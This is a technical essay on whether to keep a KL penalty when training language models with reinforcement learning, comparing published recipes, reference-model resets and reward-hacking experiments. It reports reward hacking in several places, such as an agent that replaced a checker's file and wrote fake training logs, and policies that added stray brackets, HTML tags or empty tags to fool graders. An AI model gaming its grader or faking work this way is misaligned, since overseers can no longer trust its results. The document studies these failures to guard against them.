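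As training went on, however, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrank. Even with a coefficient of 0.0001, the KL term can be the largest part of a GRPO loss, because the advantages in a group cancel and the reward part averages about zero. But with k3, the formula printed in the report, the penalty's effect on the gradient at a token outweighs that of an advantage of −1 only if the reference model gives the token about 10,000 times the probability that the policy does. The penalty is therefore more likely to hinder learning during sudden KL spikes than during steady drift.

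Training took eight runs. When validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, the team reset the reference model and cleared the optimizer's running averages.

| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, without instruction following | Validation scores rose, then fell |
| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Added instruction following | Responses suddenly lengthened because the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
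| 4 and 5 | Penalized responses that did not end properly | Responses shortened somewhat; gains leveled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16; two resets | Scores and response length rose |
| 8 | Context of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000; 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic gain came from better formatting, since the starting model did not use the required answer tags and so failed even easy puzzles.

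The second run is the best evidence for resets because it kept the first run's settings. When the team instead extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. But the reset both replaced the reference model and cleared the optimizer, so we can't tell from this comparison which change made the difference. The later resets came with new data, new rewards or more responses per prompt, so their effect is even harder to isolate.

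NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that the original ProRL trained for 2,000 steps and ProRL v2 for more than 3,000. ProRL v2 resets the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL spikes or validation performance stalls, without resetting the optimizer. It also replaces the k3 KL estimator with k2. The 3,000-step model scored higher overall than the 2,000-step one, despite training with half the context length.

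Resets removed one obstacle to longer training, but others remained. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stagnated or began to decline.

### Why repeated resets weaken the penalty

The formula for the best policy shows what resets do to the limit on total drift. If the first round of training reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. A reset makes this policy the new reference model, and the next round multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $i$ rounds, the policy is

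$$\pi_i\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{i\,r/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta/i)}$$

which is the optimum for the original reference model with a coefficient of $\beta/i$.

In the earlier example, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that succeeds 10 percent of the time, the success rate rises to 23 percent after one round, 45 percent after two, 94 percent after five and 99.96 percent after ten. No round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from that round's reference model. The ten per-round KLs add up to 0.44 nats, but after ten rounds the policy's KL from the original model is 2.3 nats. With regular resets, the penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round but sets no fixed limit on the total.

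Ackermann and colleagues tested the prediction on a summarization task. A KL coefficient of 0.3 with the reference model reset every 200 steps should match a coefficient of 0.06 without resets after five rounds, and the two runs did reach similar reward model scores at about that point. They differed in true quality, which is relevant to reward hacking, but the theory covers only the optimum of the reward being trained on.

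Their results suggest that a run with resets needs a larger KL coefficient; theirs was several times the value that worked without resets. The results also suggest making each round long enough for the reward to level off. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between quality and drift, but they settled on 200 steps because 400 required too much computation.

Resetting the reference model after validation scores drop can make a damaged policy the new reference. Copying the best recent checkpoint is safer than copying the latest weights, and both the policy and the reference model can restart from that checkpoint.

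Other projects use a moving reference model to slow the policy's drift. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models with a reward that favors shorter answers. A policy that changes too fast under this reward can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Refreshing the reference model at fixed intervals lets the answers shorten gradually. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces sudden resets with an exponential moving average of the policy, so the reference model changes continuously while lagging behind it.

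### The cost of a reference model

The reference model never trains, so it needs memory for its weights but not for gradients or optimizer averages. At 2 bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter reference model takes 14 GB. Training the policy with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB, so the reference model adds about an eighth. If training changes only a small adapter on top of frozen weights, switching the adapter off recovers the original model, so no second copy is needed. Resetting the reference model to the current policy then requires saving a copy of the adapter.

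The reference model adds one forward pass over each response. Because the model is frozen, the program can store its log-probabilities and reuse them for every update on that batch. In one set of mathematics runs by Ackermann and colleagues, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. A forward pass needs about a third of the computation of an update, so a reference model would have added roughly 0.02 seconds, or 0.3 percent, to each step. A full-vocabulary KL takes more memory. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, the reference probabilities for one 1,000-token response fill about 200 MB at 16-bit precision.

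## Deciding whether to drop the KL penalty

Training with a reference model takes few extra resources, yet many developers now train without one. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help the models learn, and that the penalty is now disappearing from recipes for agents, which use tools over many turns. Many of the resulting models are very good, but they are weak evidence that a low learning rate and clipping are enough to control drift, because most of these recipes changed several things at once and few of their developers published how far the model had moved or what it had lost.

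### Five published recipes

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty in both *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1*. Three later projects trained without one. ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics in *DAPO* (2025). In *Aryabhata 2* (2026), Rastogi, Singh and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model to answer questions from Indian entrance exams. In *TMAX* (2026), Ivison, Yin and colleagues trained agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal.

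| Recipe | KL coefficient | Learning rate | Clip and updates per batch | Reward | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | One update, so the clip has no effect | Reward model | Standard guard against over-optimizing a reward model |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon=10$; 16 updates | Rules, plus a language reward | Resets balance exploration and stability |
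| *DAPO* | 0 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.2 below, 0.28 above; 16 updates | Rules | Long reasoning moves far from the start |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 0 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | Asymmetric clip; on-policy | Rules for answer and format | A reference model did not fit in memory |
| Ivison and colleagues | 0 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | DPPO with a threshold of 0.1; data up to 4 steps old | Test programs | A small penalty lowered reward |

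All three recipes without a penalty used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the recipe with the highest rate in the table used a penalty. DeepSeek used that recipe's rate and penalty coefficient for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained straight from a base model for 10,400 steps. If DeepSeek used Adam, a typical weight moved about $3\times10^{-4}$ by the earlier estimate of $\eta\sqrt{T}$, some 14 times as far as in the 500 steps that Ivison and colleagues ran. The shorter run's success without a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the longer run could have gone without one.

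DeepSeek's penalty was weak. DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which divided the R1-Zero run into 26 rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the final policy would have been the optimum for a single penalty against the original model with a coefficient of about 0.00004. The rounds probably stopped well short of their optima.

The clip value in *DeepSeek-R1*, $\varepsilon=10$, is hard to interpret because its effect depends on whether the ratio is computed per token or per response. The clipping interval runs from −9 to 11. For single tokens, this clips almost nothing. A token with a negative advantage never reaches the lower limit, because a ratio can't be negative, and a token with a positive advantage must become 11 times as probable to reach the upper one. But the printed formula uses the probability of a whole response, and a 10,000-token response reaches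 a ratio of 11 when its tokens become, on average, 0.024 percent more probable. DeepSeek warns that a lower value cuts off the gradients of many tokens and a higher one may cause instability, so anyone copying the number needs to know which ratio it applies to.

### How far long reasoning has to move

*DAPO* argues against the KL penalty in one short paragraph. Developers who train a model on human preferences want to change its behavior while keeping it close to the initial model. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from the initial model, so the paper concludes that the penalty is unnecessary.

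That premise shows that a penalty can hinder training, but not that the drift is harmless. How much the penalty hinders training depends on its coefficient and on response length. Suppose a policy diverges from its reference by 0.01 nats per token. Over the 1,024 tokens that *DeepSeekMath* allowed, the divergence totals about 10 nats, so the penalty is 0.4 at that paper's coefficient of 0.04. Over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, the penalty is 4. This exceeds the reward for success on a prompt the model solves half the time, where GRPO's standardized reward is only 2 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty for the same drift is 0.1. This is a good reason not to use the *DeepSeekMath* coefficient for long reasoning, but a poor reason to reject a small coefficient.

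A small KL penalty does not have to prevent a base model from learning to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a coefficient of 0.001 and regular resets of the reference model. It learned to write reasoning of hundreds to thousands of tokens, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. However, it started from a base model, which had less existing behavior to preserve than a finished assistant would. ProRL kept a small penalty partly because its starting model already reasoned coherently.

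### Verifiers and what they leave out

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the KL penalty because their reward comes from a rule-based verifier instead of a reward model. Their paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. They point out that developers train a reward model on responses from the reference model, so its scores are reliable only for similar text, and the penalty keeps the policy's responses similar. A rule-based verifier doesn't have this limitation, so they remove the penalty, which also saves memory and computation. They add that removing it may improve performance, citing the Open-Reasoner-Zero project. But they set the coefficient to zero in all their experiments, so their own results don't compare training with and without the penalty.

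This is a better argument than the one from distance. A verifier that correctly compares a final answer with the known one remains correct however strange the preceding text is, so a developer who trusts it has one less reason to keep the policy near its starting point.

Even when a verifier is right about everything it checks, the model can get worse in ways it doesn't check. When Rastogi and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, their model often finished its hidden reasoning and then gave a bare answer, with no explanation for the student. They solved this by multiplying the accuracy reward by a format reward, and only final answers of at least 500 characters that make up 30 to 70 percent of the output get the full format reward. Such a reward restores one chosen quality, while a KL penalty pulls the model to some extent toward all of the starting model's habits, good and bad.

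A weak KL penalty may not be enough on its own, however. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning despite a penalty coefficient of 0.001. For the first stage of R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. In the second stage, it used learned reward models for general requests only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

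Some verifiers also accept poor reasoning. *Euston* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether mathematical statements are true or false. The training data contain equal numbers of each, so a blind guess earns the full reward half the time, whatever reasoning comes before it. The training uses a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. The paper calls this penalty low and, for that reason, treats its test of general ability as "load-bearing rather than a formality". Developers who keep a low coefficient still need to run that test, as do those who set the coefficient to zero.

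### Memory, speed and early stopping

Saving memory is a practical reason to drop the penalty, but it has no bearing on whether the drift is safe. Rastogi and colleagues found that the policy and a reference model would not fit together in the memory of their two H100 GPUs. But they were training only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the frozen weights, which held 0.15 percent of the model's parameters. They could have switched the adapters off to recover the reference model, and so computed the penalty without holding a second copy in memory.

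According to Lambert, the Chinese lab Zhipu removed the penalty when training its open-weight model GLM-5 "to accelerate RL improvement". The extra forward pass takes little compute, so skipping it probably explains little of the speedup. Most of the gain must come from removing the pull toward the reference model, which lets the reward rise in fewer steps. A faster rise is valuable in an expensive run, but it doesn't mean the final model is better.

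An older experiment suggests that a KL penalty may do little more than slow the policy's drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes policies trained on a proxy reward model and then graded by a "gold" reward model, which stands in for human judgment. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier in training, but it did not improve the score at any given KL from the starting policy. The researchers judged this effect equivalent to early stopping. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they set it to zero in all their other experiments, even though the reward was a learned model.

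If that result holds elsewhere, a developer can replace the penalty with early stopping. The developer would need a score that training does not optimize, such as the gold model's score in that experiment or performance on held-out tasks, and would need to check it often enough to catch the peak. The training reward is not a safe guide to when to stop, because it may keep rising long after quality has started to fall.

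In the same paper, PPO's clipped objective still restrained each policy's drift from a recent one, even without a KL penalty. In a well-tuned implementation, this made the KL from the original model grow much more slowly. The researchers could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

### Kimi and restraint toward the sampling policy

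Sources appear to conflict on whether the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a KL penalty to train its Kimi models. Lambert reports that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues, in their work on reward hacking, say that Kimi kept a KL penalty for stability.

Both accounts can be right if they refer to different anchors. Lambert means a penalty toward a fixed reference model, and he describes Kimi as restricting the log ratio between the policy and the sampling policy to an interval. A developer could fairly say that such a term keeps the policy close for stability. This is the most likely explanation, though an interval that removes gradients differs from a penalty that pulls the policy back. Under either reading, Kimi is weak evidence for penalizing total drift, because its anchor moves with every batch.

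A recipe's zero KL coefficient is also weak evidence for training with no restraint. Lambert says that developers of agents now limit drift from the sampling policy instead of the reference model. GLM-5, for example, uses IcePop. This restraint can be essential, since Kaddour found that GRPO collapsed without its penalty toward the sampling policy. Copying a recipe's zero coefficient without what replaced the penalty therefore doesn't reproduce the recipe.

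### Experiments that vary the penalty

Few experiments vary only the KL coefficient. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares coefficients of 0.001 and 0.04 in GRPO training on satellite images.

| Coefficient | Classification | Visual questions | Locating objects | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 56.3 | 65.8 | 31.4 | 57.2 |
| 0.04 | 53.9 | 63.6 | 30.7 | 57.8 |

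The smaller coefficient did better on three of the four measures, by at most 2.4 points. More surprisingly, training with the larger coefficient became unstable. For about 200 steps, responses suddenly became long and often nonsensical, then returned to normal. A stronger penalty is supposed to prevent such instability. One possible cause is that k3, GRPO's usual estimator, can produce a very large gradient from a token whose probability under the policy has fallen close to zero. A single pair of runs can't confirm this cause, but it does show that raising the coefficient doesn't reliably stabilize training. Neither run set the coefficient to zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty could be dropped altogether.

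On visual-spatial questions, the evidence favors keeping a very small penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented collapse, which is a tenth of the value that worked better for satellite images. The researchers suggest that their result may be specific to this kind of problem, since other groups had reported better performance without a penalty. Despite their attention to stability, the model also exploited their reward. It left its reasoning section empty, and after they added a reward for length, some responses just contained extra pairs of empty tags.

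In Gan and colleagues' web-agent runs, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent a collapse also prevented any visible improvement, while a lower learning rate avoided the collapse without a penalty. When a high learning rate causes the collapse, lowering it is better than adding a penalty.

These experiments had conflicting results on whether a KL penalty stabilizes training, and they covered different models, tasks and coefficients, so a developer can't rely on them to decide whether a new setup needs one. In all of them, though, the useful coefficients were small, and large ones reduced learning or caused other problems.

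### Terminal agents in TMax

Ivison and colleagues, at Ai2 and the University of Washington, give one of the more informative accounts of training without a KL penalty because they describe what went wrong. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate 14,600 tasks in nine areas, such as security, debugging and data processing. Each task came with its own files and a program to score the result. Their main model started from Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model that had already been through extensive post-training, and they did no further supervised fine-tuning on it.

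Every batch contained 32 attempts at each of 8 tasks. An attempt could use up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens. Generation and training ran at the same time, so the data could be up to four steps old. The learning rate stayed at $1\times10^{-6}$ for 500 steps. DPPO, with a threshold of 10 percentage points, replaced GRPO's ratio clip.

The model's score rose from 41.9 to 57.2 percent on Terminal-Bench Lite and from 16.1 to 28.8 percent on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. But training was often unstable, and runs frequently collapsed after 300 steps.

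One cause of the collapse was numerical mismatch between the generating and training programs, which Qwen3.5's hybrid architecture made more common. Computing the model's output layer in 32-bit precision greatly reduced the largest gaps. The collapse was less severe with DPPO than with GRPO, which used clip limits of 0.2 below and 0.272 above but otherwise had matching settings. Training was also more stable with 32 attempts per task than with 8.

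Long episodes made the instability worse. It increased after 10 model turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5, but many tasks needed more than 20. Qwen3-8B had similar problems, so the newer architecture was not the only cause.

Ivison and colleagues also tried a small KL penalty toward the reference model. It made the collapse less severe but lowered overall reward compared with runs without it, and they left it out of the final recipe. They give neither the coefficient nor a reward curve for this comparison, so we can't tell whether a smaller coefficient would have kept most of the benefit with a smaller loss of reward, or whether a reference reset would have helped.

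The lower reward was also measured during training. They report no benchmark score for the penalized run, so the penalty may have reduced ability less than it reduced reward. Their trainer dropped groups in which every attempt got the same reward. If it did so in this run, the penalty applied only to tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and did not directly constrain it on tasks it had mastered.

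They also used early stopping. They evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one with the best score on Terminal-Bench Lite, so if a run collapsed at step 350, they could still use the model from step 300. This helps explain how a recipe with frequent collapses produced a strong model. It also means that the published model's success does not show that learning rate and DPPO kept the whole run under control.

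Lambert, a co-author of the paper, concludes that the critical problem in long agent runs is drift from the sampling policy, not from the starting model. The effects of numerical precision, DPPO and episode length support his view. The softer collapse under a KL penalty fits it less well but doesn't refute it, because a pull toward the reference model can also slow movement between batches. It would be good evidence for his view if several runs collapsed at very different KL distances from the starting model, but always after the two programs' probabilities had diverged.

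A lower learning rate might also have helped, as it did in *Beyond Precision*, where the mathematics runs collapsed at about the same step. It may not work as well for Ivison and colleagues, because their episodes were far longer than the mathematics responses.

The paper reports some checks for side effects. Success on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 44.0 to 53.5 percent, and accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose from 73.3 to 91.1 percent. These gains suggest that the training did not damage nearby skills. But both scores come from the terminal setup, and the paper has no AIME score for the trained model in an ordinary single exchange.

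A light manual check of the first version's evaluation runs found cheating that the original Qwen model had not shown. In two runs, the agent replaced a file that the checker relied on. In two others, it was supposed to train an image classifier but wrote a fake program and fake training logs. All of these attempts scored zero, so they did not inflate the results. The check did not include a model trained with the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty would have prevented this behavior.

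### Whether a low rate and clipping are enough

The results in *DAPO* are a good test of whether success implies sufficiency. Its GRPO baseline scored 30 on AIME 2024, and the full recipe scored 50. *DAPO* breaks down the gain as follows.

| Change, added in order | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip limit | 38 |
| Penalize overlong responses gradually | 41 |
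| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Skip prompts with all right or all wrong answers | 50 |

These five changes account for the whole 20 points, and removing the KL penalty is not one of them. The results show that a strong mathematics model is possible without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. They also come from a mathematics competition, so they don't measure what happened to the model's other abilities.

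Clipping cannot replace the KL penalty, because it compares the policy with the one that generated the batch, not with the reference policy. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, nevertheless sets the KL coefficient to zero and credits clipping with preventing "excessive deviation from the reference policy." In the paper's printed loss, the denominator of the ratio is the current policy itself, which the program treats as a constant when differentiating, so the ratio always equals 1 and clipping would do nothing. If that loss is read literally, only the learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$ and the limit of 1,000 steps restrict total drift.

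The learning rate limits how far a policy drifts over a short run, but not in which direction. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a KL coefficient of zero, the objective contains only expected reward and no reference to the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting. If the reward is 0 or 1, every policy that always succeeds is then equally good. One such policy keeps all of the starting model's correct solutions in their original proportions, while another gives the same solution every time. Any positive KL coefficient makes the objective favor the first.

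A tiny KL coefficient picks out a unique best policy in theory, but it may not move a real run toward that policy before training ends. In the earlier example of a reference model that is right 10 percent of the time, the policy that keeps all of the reference model's correct solutions has a KL of 2.3 nats. A policy that always gives one particular response, to which the reference model assigned a probability of $10^{-20}$, has a KL of 46 nats. At a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalties for these two policies differ by about 0.004, which the noise in a batch of 0/1 rewards can easily hide. At 0.001, they differ by about 0.04.

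There is evidence that a low learning rate, a limit on per-update drift and careful checkpoint selection can produce strong models when the reward comes from a good verifier. There is much less evidence that these methods preserve what the reward does not measure. Ivison and colleagues tested some related skills, and the recipe in *Euston* includes a test of general ability, but most arguments for dropping the penalty still rely mainly on scores on the training task.

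A developer can test whether to drop the penalty with two or three pairs of runs. The runs in each pair should share a starting model, data, learning rate and update rule, but one should use a KL coefficient of zero and the other a small value such as 0.001. Both should log the KL from the original model on a fixed set of prompts, including prompts outside the training subject. It is better to compare checkpoints with the same held-out score on the training task than checkpoints from the same step, because the penalized run may simply learn more slowly.

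If the checkpoints also match on everything else, the penalty is acting like early stopping, and saving checkpoints can replace it. If the penalized model keeps abilities that the unpenalized one loses, the penalty is worth the extra training time. The comparison runs need to be as long as the real one, since a comparison that ended at step 200 would have missed the collapses in TMax.

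## Checking for reward hacking

A rising proxy reward can't show whether a run is reward hacking, with or without a KL penalty. The KL divergence can't either, because a policy can move the same distance by improving its answers or by learning to fool its grader.

### How true reward rises and falls

The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained much smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to score well on a proxy, and graded the results with the gold model.

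The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given proxy. The score peaks at $d_\star=e^{a/b-1}$. Measured against that peak, the curve has the same shape whatever the constants:

$$\frac{R(k\,d_\star)}{R(d_\star)}=k\,(1-\ln k)$$

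With no penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run that stops at half the ideal number of steps keeps 85 percent of the best possible gain. A run that goes on for twice the ideal number keeps 61 percent, and by 2.7 times the whole gain is gone. Stopping too early is therefore cheaper than stopping too late by the same factor. (The fit probably fails very close to the start, where the formula has an infinite slope.)

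The KL at the peak is not a reliable guide for other training runs. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labeled pairs were little better than chance. The peak also depends on the optimization method. Picking the best of 1,000 responses by proxy score has a KL of only 5.9 nats, and with this method the gold score rose and then fell at much lower KL than with PPO. The researchers warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized a reward.

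In these OpenAI experiments, a KL penalty did no more than early stopping would have, though the researchers cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge that grades without reasoning first. The KL coefficient ranged from 0 to 0.1, and reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every value tested.

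### Where a penalty did help

Ackermann and colleagues got a different result. They compared runs with no regularization, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularization, their proposed alternative. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a learned reward model provided the reward, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged whether the trained model's answers beat reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward came either from rules or from a weak judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for GSM8K, in percent.

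| Reward | Policy size | Before RL | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, AlpacaFarm | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model, AlpacaFarm | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, AlpacaFarm | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Weak judge, GSM8K | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Weak judge, GSM8K | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
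| Rules, GSM8K | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules, GSM8K | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The AlpacaFarm runs all used early stopping, but at 3 billion parameters the unregularized runs still fell 8.6 points short of the penalized ones. This suggests that the KL penalty did more in these runs than early stopping does. The two teams' results may differ because the OpenAI runs still had PPO's limit on per-update drift when the penalty was zero. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and only the learning rate restrained the policy. An explicit penalty may add little when PPO's limit is working, and a lot when it isn't. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two teams also used different models and reward models.

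The run with the weak judge and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy is the clearest evidence that a small learning rate is not enough to prevent reward hacking. With a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and no KL penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. In the matching runs with the smaller policy, the judge's scores climbed steeply while true accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to print extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give high scores by mistake.

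With a rule-based reward, the KL penalty hurt at least the smaller policy, which lost 8 points. Ackermann and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, carried over from their reward-model experiments without tuning. That is 50 times the 0.001 commonly used with verifiers, so the result is evidence against a strong penalty but not a weak one.

Even the rule-based reward could be exploited, because a correct answer earned up to 2 points while the formatting terms together added up to 3. Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy concentrated on formatting and ended up less accurate than with gradient regularization. A smaller weight on formatting might have fixed this without changing the optimizer.

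### How gradient regularization works

Gradient regularization penalizes the steepness of the objective at the current weights instead of the distance from a reference model. If $L$ is the training loss, the method minimizes

$$L(\theta)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$$

The gradient of the extra term involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large model. The program approximates them with a second gradient. It computes $g_1=\nabla L(\theta)$, shifts the weights to $\theta+s\,g_1$ for a small $s$, computes the gradient $g_2$ there, and returns to the original weights to make the update

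$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big[g_1+\frac{\lambda}{s}(g_2-g_1)\Big]$$

In the mathematics runs, $\lambda$ and $s$ were both 0.001, so apart from gradient clipping the bracket reduces to $g_2$. The update computes the gradient at a point where the loss is slightly worse and applies it to the current parameters. Both gradients use the same responses. The update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, which is still a small part of each step.

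Steering the policy toward flatter regions should reduce reward hacking because exploits tend to be sharp. For example, adding a few brackets barely changes what an answer means, so the true reward should barely change, and a proxy reward that jumps at that point is probably wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for policies that choose points in a continuous space with Gaussian noise, which language models don't do. They also point out that a proxy can be both flat and wrong, in which case the method could encourage hacking.

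The experiments support the idea better than the proof does. In summarization runs, the reward model's errors on the policy's outputs fell when the gradient norm fell. With three reward models on AlpacaFarm, gradient regularization had its largest advantage when the reward model was weak, but reference resets did slightly better with the strongest one.

### True reward after reference resets

Repeated resets achieved about the same proxy reward as a smaller fixed KL coefficient, but higher gold scores. On summarization, Ackermann and colleagues used a gold reward model to pick winners between GRPO with resets and GRPO with its best fixed coefficient.

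| Starting model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On Pythia 1B, no fixed KL coefficient performed as well as resets. One proposed explanation is that resets regularize the gradient indirectly. After each reset, the gradient norm jumps and the reward rises quickly. Once the reward levels off, the norm declines and the policy settles in a flatter region, where the reward model makes fewer mistakes. This takes many extra steps per round. Resets are also not a reliable fix, since on AlpacaFarm they beat the fixed penalty only for the smallest model and lost by 3.6 points at 3 billion parameters.

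### How a tiny KL can hide a huge error

A KL limit restricts how far the policy moves, but the reward still determines the direction. If the reward has extreme errors, even a short move can be bad. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true utility plus an error and analyzes how much a policy can gain from the error alone.

Whether a KL penalty can prevent reward hacking depends on how rare large errors in the proxy reward are. Suppose that, under the starting model, an error above $t$ occurs with probability $1/t^2$. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in one percent of responses raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, at a KL of 0.08 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000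 responses gains as much, at a KL of 0.00015 nats. Its true utility barely changes, because nearly all of its responses are unchanged. If the probability of an error above $t$ is instead $e^{-t}$, both policies have a KL of about 10 nats, and a penalty can outweigh the gain in proxy reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, the best policy under a weak enough penalty reaches arbitrarily high utility. Independence is doubtful in practice, since an answer's length or confidence may affect both the error and the answer's quality.

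Two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed in tests. In a search for token sequences that would score very high on one of them, the best sequence found was so improbable that using it one percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Training might also never find the policies in the theorem, which are only one family among many that score well.

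Bounded rewards, such as those from 0/1 verifiers and judges with a five-point scale, rule out this failure. But the policy that fell to 1.9 percent had a bounded reward, so reward hacking can occur without extreme errors, as long as the policy can reliably reproduce ordinary ones.

### When the reward model stops ranking correctly

Reward models also lose accuracy as the policy drifts. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured how often a proxy and a gold model agreed when ranking the policy's current responses. Under Dr. GRPO, agreement fell toward chance (50 percent) at high KL. Training at that point is close to random with respect to quality, because advantages with the wrong sign make worse responses more probable.

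Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses whose advantage could easily change sign. For response $j$ in a group, they compute

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

where $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the response and $\bar h$ is the group average. This is the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the advantage. A response with a small advantage or an unusual representation has a small $\Delta_j$, and the method shrinks or even reverses its contribution to the update.

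The SignCert-PO experiments also varied the KL coefficient on summarization with Pythia 1B. At 0.001 the gold score collapsed with both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO. At 0.005 and 0.01 SignCert-PO did better, and at 0.01 its win rate was 60 percent, against 21 percent for Dr. GRPO. SignCert-PO therefore worked over a wider range of coefficients but still needed a penalty. Early stopping did not close the gap, because Dr. GRPO's best gold score at any point, reached at a KL of about 100 nats, was below SignCert-PO's final score.

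The baseline in that comparison may have been weak. On the same task and model size, Ackermann and colleagues tried KL coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08, and plain GRPO with the best one won 62 percent of comparisons. They trained their reward model on more than twice as many labeled pairs, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the baseline's coefficient of 0.01 was probably too low for a learned reward.

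### Wrong answers that a verifier accepts

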